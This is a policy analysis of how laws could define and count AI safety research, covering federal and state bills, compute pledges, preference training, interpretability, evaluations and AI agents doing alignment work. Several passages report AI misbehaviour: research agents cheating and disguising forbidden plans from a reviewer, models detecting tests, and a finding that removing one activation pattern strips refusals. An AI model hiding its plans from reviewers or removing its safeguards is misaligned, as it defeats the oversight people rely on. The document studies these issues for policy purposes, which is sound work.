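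Anthropic's draft federal bill comes closer to a rule on results. Under the bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

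### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026 senators discussed a broader rule that would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand evidence of those precautions and send government auditors to test products, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

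A duty of care appeals to drafters because an official would judge a developer's precautions as a whole, without sorting its research budget into safety and capability.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, ruled out committee action before the November election. President Trump had also suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

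Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Cruz now hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The talks had produced no law by December 2026.

In the House, Representative Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which grew out of her June draft with Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarize in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Because it too would regulate disclosure and audits, it would not need a research quota.

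### ARI's move to standards and audits

In 2025, ARI proposed a tax credit for eight research fields. In August 2026, it published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that would regulate developers directly. Haykel, who had written the longer explanation of the credit, was the plan's principal author. The plan would cover developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

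Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and raise them over time. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never delegate the second. In an emergency, officials could halt a model for 72 hours and would then have to ask a court for more time. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

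This plan fixes the main weakness of the state laws, since a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a poor framework. It also requires each developer to explain how it evaluates each risk and why its methods are sufficient. A developer without a good test for loss of control would have to create one or use someone else's, whether or not a statute called that work safety research.

### How a subsidy can make a race more dangerous

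An economic model offers another reason to be wary of subsidizing research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance (*x*) and safety (*y*):

performance = *B* × *x*ᵝ

safety = *A* × *y*ᵅ / performanceᶿ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β determine how fast the results grow with compute. The last parameter, θ, describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

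A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone. The developers choose their spending once, at the same time, and know one another's productivity and beliefs.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a developer with safety odds of 4 to double both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 3.36, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83 percent. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

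Subsidizing only the more cautious developer can also backfire. That developer buys more compute and becomes more competitive, so its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to offset the added risk. In some cases it is safer to subsidize the less cautious developer, because it then faces less pressure to compete, and the cautious one is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up.

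If one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing that developer is better than subsidizing the rival. If their views differ only somewhat, the subsidy often reduces safety. A subsidy large enough to put one developer beyond competition makes a disaster very unlikely, whichever developer receives it.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically. The model has one input and one round of decisions. Nobody can enter or leave the race, and the prize does not grow with performance. Developers in the model value safety only because a disaster would make them lose money or the prize.

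The subsidy in the model makes compute cheaper, and a developer can use compute for anything. This is the model's most important limit when applied to a tax law. A credit that paid only for safety research would reduce the cost of *y* alone, a case that Jensen and colleagues do not examine. But if the developer could relabel its capability work as safety research, the credit would reduce the cost of both *x* and *y*, as the model's subsidy does. The model is therefore a better argument against a loosely defined credit than against a well-defined one.

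### Risks that nobody can yet measure

The first objection to regulating results is that regulators cannot yet measure them for the gravest risks. They can count car crashes, but Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI developers have recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. Regulators therefore have no accident figures for comparing developers' safety on these risks. They would have to rely on tests, and many safety benchmarks partly measure capability.

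In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She finds no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Even tests for cyber and biological capabilities are unsettled. She adds that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo it.

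The history of the seat belt also supports this reply. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before the federal requirement, so Congress already knew of a solution. Arbel writes that AI does not yet have its three-point seat belt. A legislature that wants one may have to fund research before it can set a standard.

### Research that benefits competitors

A second reply is that safety research often helps companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting deception in models would cost $100 million to develop and save each of five developers $40 million in meeting a safety standard. Together they would save $200 million, but no developer alone would spend $100 million to save $40 million. Each might wait for another to develop the method, or use a more expensive one that it could keep to itself.

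Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. One of his remedies is to let the inventor patent the method but require it to license the patent on fair terms. In the example, the inventor would break even if each of the other four developers paid $15 million. A grant or a tax credit could also cover the shortfall, but only if the law defined which research qualified.

Arbel sees incentives as a complement to rules. He argues that subsidized research would help regulators work out what to require and could establish practices that courts later treat as reasonable care. He also thinks incentives have little downside, which is too optimistic if a loose credit can have the effect that Jensen and colleagues describe.

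His political argument has weakened since he made it in April 2026, when he saw little support for mandates in Washington. An NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite found that AI and data centers mattered a great deal to most voters when they chose a candidate. But a tax credit may still be easier to pass than a mandate while Trump is president.

Some of Arbel's incentives reward results. He suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent of the price for customers who buy AI services certified as safe. The government would not have to classify any research, but somebody would have to decide what "safe" means.

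### "Severe", "reasonable" and "adequate"

A law that regulates results avoids defining safety research but must define other terms that are also hard to define. Khan found that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability rely on the term. The proposal sets no standard of care, so a company could not tell what conduct would make it liable. Khan also expects a long dispute over how to define "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later, which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

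A precise definition can also exclude cases it was meant to cover. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. But the breach began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

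"Reasonable", the central word in the Senate talks, has a long history in negligence law. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as reasonable under the proposal. One well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under this test, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 percentage point is worth up to $10 million a year, while one that cuts it by 0.01 points is worth up to $100,000. Nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer for precautions against loss of control.

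A developer would probably also offer its research budget as evidence of reasonable care. The company in the earlier example could report $1 billion of safety research, including its $700 million of preference training, and an official would have to decide how much weight to give that figure. That decision would matter less than it would under a spending floor, because the official could weigh spending alongside other evidence and would not have to approve or reject every project.

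ARI would have the regulator define "adequate" through its standards, which is better than letting developers define it. But ARI also promises that no new standard will give the public a smaller margin of safety than the last one. To keep that promise, the regulator would need a way to measure the margin.

The plan also needs a definition of safety work. Developers would report every quarter how far AI systems have taken over their research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories. ARI would require public summaries for only one category, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". A developer that wanted to keep a project out of public view would therefore have a reason not to classify it as safety work, the reverse of its incentive under a floor.

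## How the definitions treat disputed research

Legislators who fund or require safety research have to classify projects that researchers themselves disagree about, especially work that makes models both safer and more useful. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, has argued that alignment and capability research are not always opposites. The post *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* agrees, although it criticizes other parts of the company's approach. An auditor still has to decide how much of a developer's spending counts as safety research.

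### Preference training

Preference training relies on the idea that people can often recognize good behavior that they could not describe in a formula. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, according to *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of 20 objections to the method. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Developers now usually train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions to score far more answers than people could read.

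Many researchers count the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research because a system that learns from human judgments is more likely to do what people want than one that follows a badly written formula. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still endorsed his reasons for working on the method from 2017 to 2020 and discussed the arguments that the research had done more harm than good. Defenders of the early work generally say that developers would eventually have needed such a method, so it was better to have a version whose faults researchers could study. More ambitious ideas, such as using AI assistants to help people judge work they cannot check alone, also depend on training from human judgments.

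Critics think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more for products than for safety, and they can point to OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted at the time that a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, which gave people who cared only about capability a reason to take an interest. Performance here meant how much people liked the answers, which matters to paying customers. The smaller model did not necessarily know as much as the larger one, and OpenAI reported that the training could lower scores on some standard academic tests. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, credits the method with enabling ChatGPT's success. Critics believe this success attracted investment, sped up capability work and left less time for safety research.

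Some also doubt that the training improves safety. Raters approve of what convinces them, so a model can learn to be persuasive instead of truthful. The training may also hide a model's bad behavior without removing its cause.

A drafter does not have to settle whether the early research on preference training did more good than harm, which is hard to judge because nobody knows how soon other companies would have developed the method. Preference training was a research project in 2017 but is now a standard stage in preparing a model for release. Even if Christiano was right to help invent it, a government has little reason to pay a developer to run it on the next chatbot.

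Some research on preference training can still reasonably be counted as safety research. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* attributes a few of the method's failures mostly to weak models and suggests that they may disappear as models grow. It describes others, including the incentive to deceive raters, as more likely to matter in the future. A law could count research on that kind of deception and leave ordinary mistakes to product teams.

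Research on making the method work with fewer human judgments is harder to classify. It would help a safety team that can afford only a few expert raters, but would help product teams at least as much. Some safety researchers would rather keep such improvements private to avoid speeding up capability work. ARI's duty to publish could discourage relabeling but also increase capability spillover.

### Interpretability

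Interpretability is less controversial. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, lists it among the research directions that excited them most. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion and warns that they may not represent the field. They were interested because a model could behave well during tests and pursue a different goal later, and its internal computation might reveal this even if its answers did not.

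The main objection is that people who understand how a model works can use that knowledge to build a more capable one. In a well-known example from 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied "induction heads", small mechanisms inside a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues built a simple test of this ability and used it to design H3, an alternative to the standard language model design, the transformer. H3 did well on the test, where earlier alternatives had done poorly.

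This is evidence of capability spillover, but not strong evidence. Fu and colleagues also used an older memory test that did not come from interpretability, so they might have arrived at a similar design anyway. H3 by itself predicted text slightly less well than a transformer of similar size, and it did better only when the researchers kept two of the transformer's layers. Published cases also provide little information about what happens inside companies, which would have good reason to keep a profitable discovery secret.

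Interpretability findings can also affect safeguards directly. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Strengthening the pattern makes the model refuse more often, and removing it makes the model answer dangerous questions. Developers can use this finding to protect a model, but attackers with access to the model's parameters can use it to remove the safeguards. This risk is a reason to be careful about publishing the research, but it does not make it capability research.

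On the public evidence, the benefit to capability seems too small and uncertain to justify excluding interpretability from a safety law. A better rule would separate developing a tool from using it. If ten researchers build a tool for detecting deception and 200 product engineers later use it to find bugs in a coding assistant, the law should count the researchers' work as safety research, but not the engineers' debugging.

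### New evaluations and routine testing

To evaluate a model for a dangerous ability, testers give it tasks that require the ability, grade the results and compare them with a threshold or with human performance. Developers and regulators need these tests to know which models require stronger safeguards. The experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* were enthusiastic about "black box" evaluations, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

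Some researchers hesitate to count model testing as safety research because a test does not make the model any safer. Testing can also help capability work, since a good public benchmark gives every developer a target to train toward. Companies also have commercial reasons to test their products.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the law distinguishes research on a test from use of the test. A team that develops a new test for chemical weapons risk has to find out whether it measures the danger. The team must check whether scores on exam questions predict how much help a model would give a real novice, whether the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, and whether two graders would reach the same conclusion. Once the team has answered these questions, running the test on the next model is routine, and the existing research tax credit excludes routine testing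 for quality control.

Even an established test needs new research from time to time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in models. They validated each benchmark before including it in the experiment, and they warn that benchmarks need fresh curation as more capable models find the tasks easier. They also suggest research that would clearly count as new work, on a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model could not easily recognize as a test.

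If a developer spends $6 million to create an evaluation and $2 million to run it on each of five models, the law would count the $6 million but not the $10 million spent running it. Another $3 million spent the next year to replace questions that every new model can answer would also count. To prevent a company from rewording a few questions and claiming the whole cost again, the law could require it to explain what the old version no longer measured.

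Legislators can keep developers from neglecting routine tests under a safety research floor by requiring those tests in a separate provision, as the state laws on frontier AI partly do with their risk assessments. Developers would then have to run the tests whether or not they counted as research.

### Fairness, privacy and present-day harms

A team testing a hiring model for discrimination might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or race and compare the scores. A privacy team might look for ways to remove the personal information a model has retained from its training data. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would not count either project as safety research.

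There is a reasonable financial argument against counting fairness and privacy work toward the same required minimum as research on controlling future systems. Employers want to avoid discrimination lawsuits, so a company that sells them a hiring model already has a commercial reason to test it. A developer has much less commercial reason to study how a future system might escape its control. If both kinds of work count, the developer can meet the minimum with fairness and privacy work that its customers and the law already require.

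*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) defends a broader view of AI safety. It argues that equating safety with existential risk could exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the existential risks against safety measures in general. The paper presents AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, though it does not dismiss existential risk.

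They based this view on a review of published research. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risks they addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

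- noise and outliers, such as mislabeled or corrupted data;
- lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody understands and some privacy violations;
- system misspecification, meaning mistakes about what a system should do or how to design it;
- lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences;
- unsafe exploration, when an agent does harm while learning by trial and error;
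- adversarial attacks;
- non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change after training;
- undesirable behavior, which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards, and the papers on existential risk.

The review is good evidence that academic researchers use the word "safety" broadly, but weaker evidence of how common each kind of safety research is. The search for "robust" probably brought in many papers on ordinary accuracy, which may help explain why noise and outliers ranked first. The review may also undercount work on catastrophic risk, because its databases leave out online forums and most preprints, where much of that discussion takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge those omissions.

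The review contains little about fairness. Its search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "privacy", so the database search could find a paper on discrimination only if the paper also used one of the safety terms. The review also excluded papers that covered a very specific application and offered no broader lessons, which could rule out tests for a single hiring model.

The searches found 2,783 papers, of which 383, about 14 percent, remained after screening. Some of the rejected papers were not mainly about AI or were too specialized, while others did not state a need for safe AI as a motivation. A regulator that identified safety research by its vocabulary would count many papers that a careful reader would reject.

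Separating present-day harms from catastrophic ones can also be difficult within a single project. Chen and colleagues include social bias and privacy violations among their ten "alignment failures", along with deception and power seeking. Their agents followed the same procedure for all ten, although they settled on different training methods for different failures. A law limited to catastrophic risk might cover some of these experiments and exclude others that the same team ran on the same computers.

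The statute should name the harms it covers instead of relying on the word "safety", because academic use of the word does not determine which harms a legislature should fund research to prevent. If legislators care about both discrimination and catastrophe, they could set a separate research minimum for each, so that a developer could not use fairness tests to avoid research on loss of control. They would also need a rule for dividing projects that address both between the two minimums.

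### AI agents that do alignment research

Developers also hope to have AI systems do much of the safety research. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* defends OpenAI's earlier strategy, which combined preference training, AI assistance for human evaluators and automated alignment research. The goal was to align a system "capable enough to make more alignment progress than we can" and then rely on it for the harder problems. A developer following this strategy needs a very capable system, so it could describe a good deal of capability work as preparation for safety research.

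The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence of what such systems can do. It covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each, the researchers chose a small open model that showed the problem.

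Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel. Each agent read the survey and the others' results, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. A monitoring model checked each agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

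The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one of the benchmarks.

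For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

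The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so was partly luck. The geometric mean also penalizes first attempts heavily, because an idea that fails to improve any one benchmark scores zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check for lost capability. The study suggests that agents can find useful methods quickly when someone has already defined the problem and built the tests, but it does not show that they are better researchers than people.

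The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, while the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so the two models may differ more in other respects. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

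Using an agent to reduce deception in a model is safety research, just as it would be if a person did the work. Training a better research agent is harder to classify, because the agents in the study needed skills that capability researchers also need, such as reading papers, writing code, designing experiments and learning from failed attempts. The agents also ran on general-purpose models, which suggests that a developer may not need to train a model specifically for alignment research to automate this kind of work. With different benchmarks, much of the same system could search for ways to make models more capable.

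Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because capability research gets feedback more easily. If so, better research agents could widen the gap even if developers built them for safety. Supporters of these agents can answer that companies will automate capability research anyway, and that safety research will fall further behind if people do it without agents. That is a good argument for using agents in safety research, but it does not justify giving safety credit for general research skills that a developer would pay for anyway.

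The study's safeguards against lost capability do not rule out capability spillover. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score in college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they did not reject methods that raised those scores. They also applied this check only to the small models that the agents trained, not to the agents themselves.

Work on making research agents trustworthy has a better claim to count as safety research. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan from its reviewer. They recommend training agents whose reasoning is easier to monitor, which would help people detect such behavior.

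A law could define safety research to include using AI agents to work on safety problems and studying how to supervise those agents, but to exclude training that makes agents better researchers in general. How to value the agents' work is a separate accounting problem.

### Six projects under five definitions

The differences between the approaches are easier to see when they all apply to the same projects. Suppose the developer from the earlier example spends its $700 million on preference training and divides the $300 million for its safety teams among five other projects. The five definitions work as follows:

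- The list contains the eight fields in ARI's memo, with no exclusions.
- The purpose test requires that the main aim be to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, and that the team test alternatives.
- The spending categories are safety, mixed and other, and only the safety category counts.
- The effect test requires a larger safety gain than the project's gain in capability would predict.
- Expert reviewers read the plan and decide whether the project would add to knowledge about preventing serious harm from AI.

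The verdicts in the table are the author's own analysis. No agency or court has applied these definitions to such projects.

| Project | Cost | List | Purpose | Category | Effect | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training for a chat product | $700 million | Yes | No | No | Depends | No |
| Interpretability tool that also speeds up debugging | $80 million | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
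| Legally required evaluation, using an established test | $40 million | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New defense against misuse prompts | $60 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New fairness tests for a hiring model | $20 million | Yes | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| Training an AI alignment researcher | $100 million | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends |
| Total that counts | $1 billion | $1 billion | $240–260 million | $100 million | $60–760 million | $140–260 million |

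Only the list lets the developer meet its $1 billion floor. But each of the other approaches also excludes at least $40 million of the safety teams' work, and the spending categories exclude $200 million. A definition strict enough to keep out preference training can easily exclude work the public would want.

All five approaches accept the defense against misuse prompts as safety research. Customers gain little from a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, so its cost belongs in the safety category. A regulator can also measure how many attacks the filter stops and how many harmless questions it blocks. But this agreement depends on the reviewers' instructions, since the National Science Foundation's program excluded security against adversaries.

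Whether preference training passes the effect test could depend on how the regulator measures capability. If the regulator uses tests of knowledge and mathematics, the training may hardly raise the capability score while making the model refuse many more dangerous requests. The whole $700 million could then count. If the regulator also tests how much people like the answers, the measured capability gain would be larger and the training might fail. The *Safetywashing* study found that one such test correlated strongly with capability. The effect test therefore does not reliably prevent relabeling unless the regulator measures the qualities that customers pay for.

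The purpose test and the spending categories classify the interpretability tool differently because they treat side benefits differently. If the team built the tool to detect deception, its main aim is still safety even if it is also used for debugging. But an accountant would put its cost in the mixed category because the tool serves both safety and product development. The tool fails the effect test because understanding a model does not by itself raise a safety score, though it might pass the version that measures only capability.

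The required evaluation belongs in the safety category because the developer's only product reason to pay for it is to get legal permission to sell the model. It fails the purpose test because the team follows an established procedure and compares no alternatives, and reviewers would find no new knowledge in it. If a tax credit covered it, the government would be paying the developer to obey another law. Counting it toward a spending floor might be acceptable if legislators set the percentage with that cost in mind.

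Whether the fairness tests pass the purpose test and how the reviewers decide both depend on what "serious harm" means. California's definition of catastrophic risk would almost certainly exclude them, because it covers only mass casualties and damage above $1 billion. A definition that covered unlawful discrimination would include them. The fairness tests go into the mixed category because they also help sell the model to employers. They fail the effect test because they reveal unfair treatment without correcting it, although a later project to correct it could pass.

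The project to train an AI agent for alignment research is the hardest to classify. It passes the purpose test because the developer can honestly say that it wants the agent for alignment research. But the developer can use the same agent for capability research a month later, and the project may have the largest capability spillover of the five smaller projects. The effect test excludes the project because the training makes the agent more capable, while any safety gain appears later in other models.

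Reviewers could accept the project on conditions. They might require the developer to use the trained agent only for safety research for two years and to let auditors inspect its task logs. If the developer then used the agent to improve its next product, the $100 million would no longer count. The developer would probably accept such terms only if it really wanted a safety researcher, so reviewers would also learn something about its intentions from its response.

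## Counting shared staff, compute and AI labor

A regulator with a good definition of safety research still has to measure how much of it a developer does. This is easy when a team works only on safety and has its own budget, but much harder when a training run, an engineer or a pool of AI agents serves both safety and capability work. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute to safety research left much unsettled because it didn't specify how to count that share.

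### The 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning such systems.

The 20 percent therefore applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to later purchases, and the period ran until July 2027. The purpose was narrower than safety research in general, since OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. It was less clear who would get the compute. OpenAI first presented the team and the compute as a single effort, but later in the announcement it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute.

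OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

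One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, and the source gave several possible readings. Suppose the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023. The table shows how many it would have owed each year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
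| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The first reading requires four times as much computing as the other two. Under the last reading, a company that had provided 1 percent of its chips for three years would be exactly on schedule.

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI to describe its steps toward the 20 percent pledge or, if it did not plan to keep the pledge, to give the actual percentage (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to devote 20 percent to "safety-related research" over multiple years, in the words of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Because OpenAI said it was keeping the pledge, the senators' wording did not require it to give a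 percentage. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources and the New Yorker agree that the team got far less than 20 percent. OpenAI does not contradict them in its letter, where it denies that the compute was for that team alone. Neither account gives a figure for all of OpenAI's safety work, and the four years have not ended, so outsiders cannot establish that the company has broken its promise. OpenAI's explanation is fair about which teams would share the compute, because it said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many to contribute. The explanation is much weaker about the compute's purpose, because if the pledge covers safety research in general, OpenAI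 could count the work on ChatGPT that it originally described as separate.

A legislature that wants to require a percentage of compute for safety research should specify the total it is a percentage of, the period it covers and the work that qualifies, and require the developer to report every year. It should also measure compute in a unit that accounts for the age of the chips. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, a team with 3 percent of the company's chip-hours, all on old chips, has only about 1 percent of its computing power when the rest of the company uses new chips.

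### Seven principles for counting compute

Some laws apply only to AI models that cost more than a set amount or took more than a set amount of compute to train. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for counting toward such thresholds. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to keep that count low. Under a safety research floor, the regulator would instead calculate a share:

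safety share = qualifying safety compute / total research compute

The developer would want the safety share to have a high numerator and a low denominator. The principles are still useful, but some serve a different purpose here. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to a safety share and is not part of the original proposal.

| Principle | Use in a safety share |
|---|---|
| Count all the cost and compute of a project | Failed capability experiments stay in the total |
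| Leave out free, open resources that others made | A developer gets no credit for downloading a safety tool |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | The same test can decide which compute counts as safety |
| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer can estimate the compute behind services it buys |
| Require itemized reports that an auditor can check | The auditor can see how the developer divided each shared run |
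| Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute | The law sets a minimum safety share of each |
| Update the rules regularly | The rules can cover new kinds of work, including AI labor |

The first principle matters because a developer that counts narrowly can omit much of its real work. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from. They also criticize guidelines by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would let developers leave out discarded branches of a project. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 units of compute for research, including 200 for dedicated safety work and 2,000 for capability runs it later abandons. Its safety share is 4 percent, but leaving out the abandoned runs would raise it to 6.7 percent.

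Under the third principle, developers could exempt work only if they did it solely to reduce risks to society and it did not also make the model more capable. The examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. If a law used this test to define safety research, a separate training run that only taught refusals could qualify, but preference training that mixed refusals with more helpful answers could not. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check.

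Separate minimums for spending and compute would help with a problem like the one Leike described. Suppose the developer with the $10 billion research budget spends $4 billion on staff and $6 billion on compute, and its $300 million of safety research includes $200 million for staff and $100 million for compute. Safety accounts for 5 percent of staff costs but only 1.7 percent of compute. If the law set a minimum only for spending, the company could comply by hiring hundreds of safety researchers and giving them too few chips to run their experiments.

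Casper and colleagues define development to exclude human labor, so the principles do not cover salaries. A law on research spending would have to add rules for staff who split their time between projects.

### One training run and four safety shares

None of this determines how to divide resources that serve both safety and capability, such as the compute for a joint training run. Suppose the 5,000-unit developer also does a joint run that uses 1,100 units, 100 more than the 1,000 it would have used without the safety work. A 10 percent floor requires 500 units of qualifying work.

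| What counts from the joint run | Units from the joint run | Dedicated safety work | Safety share | 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 4% | Missed |
| The compute added for safety | 100 | 200 | 6% | Missed |
| Half | 550 | 200 | 15% | Met |
| Everything | 1,100 | 200 | 26% | Met |

The developer does the same research in every row. Even after a legislature chooses between a 10 and a 15 percent floor, the rules in an accounting manual could therefore determine whether anyone has to do more safety research.

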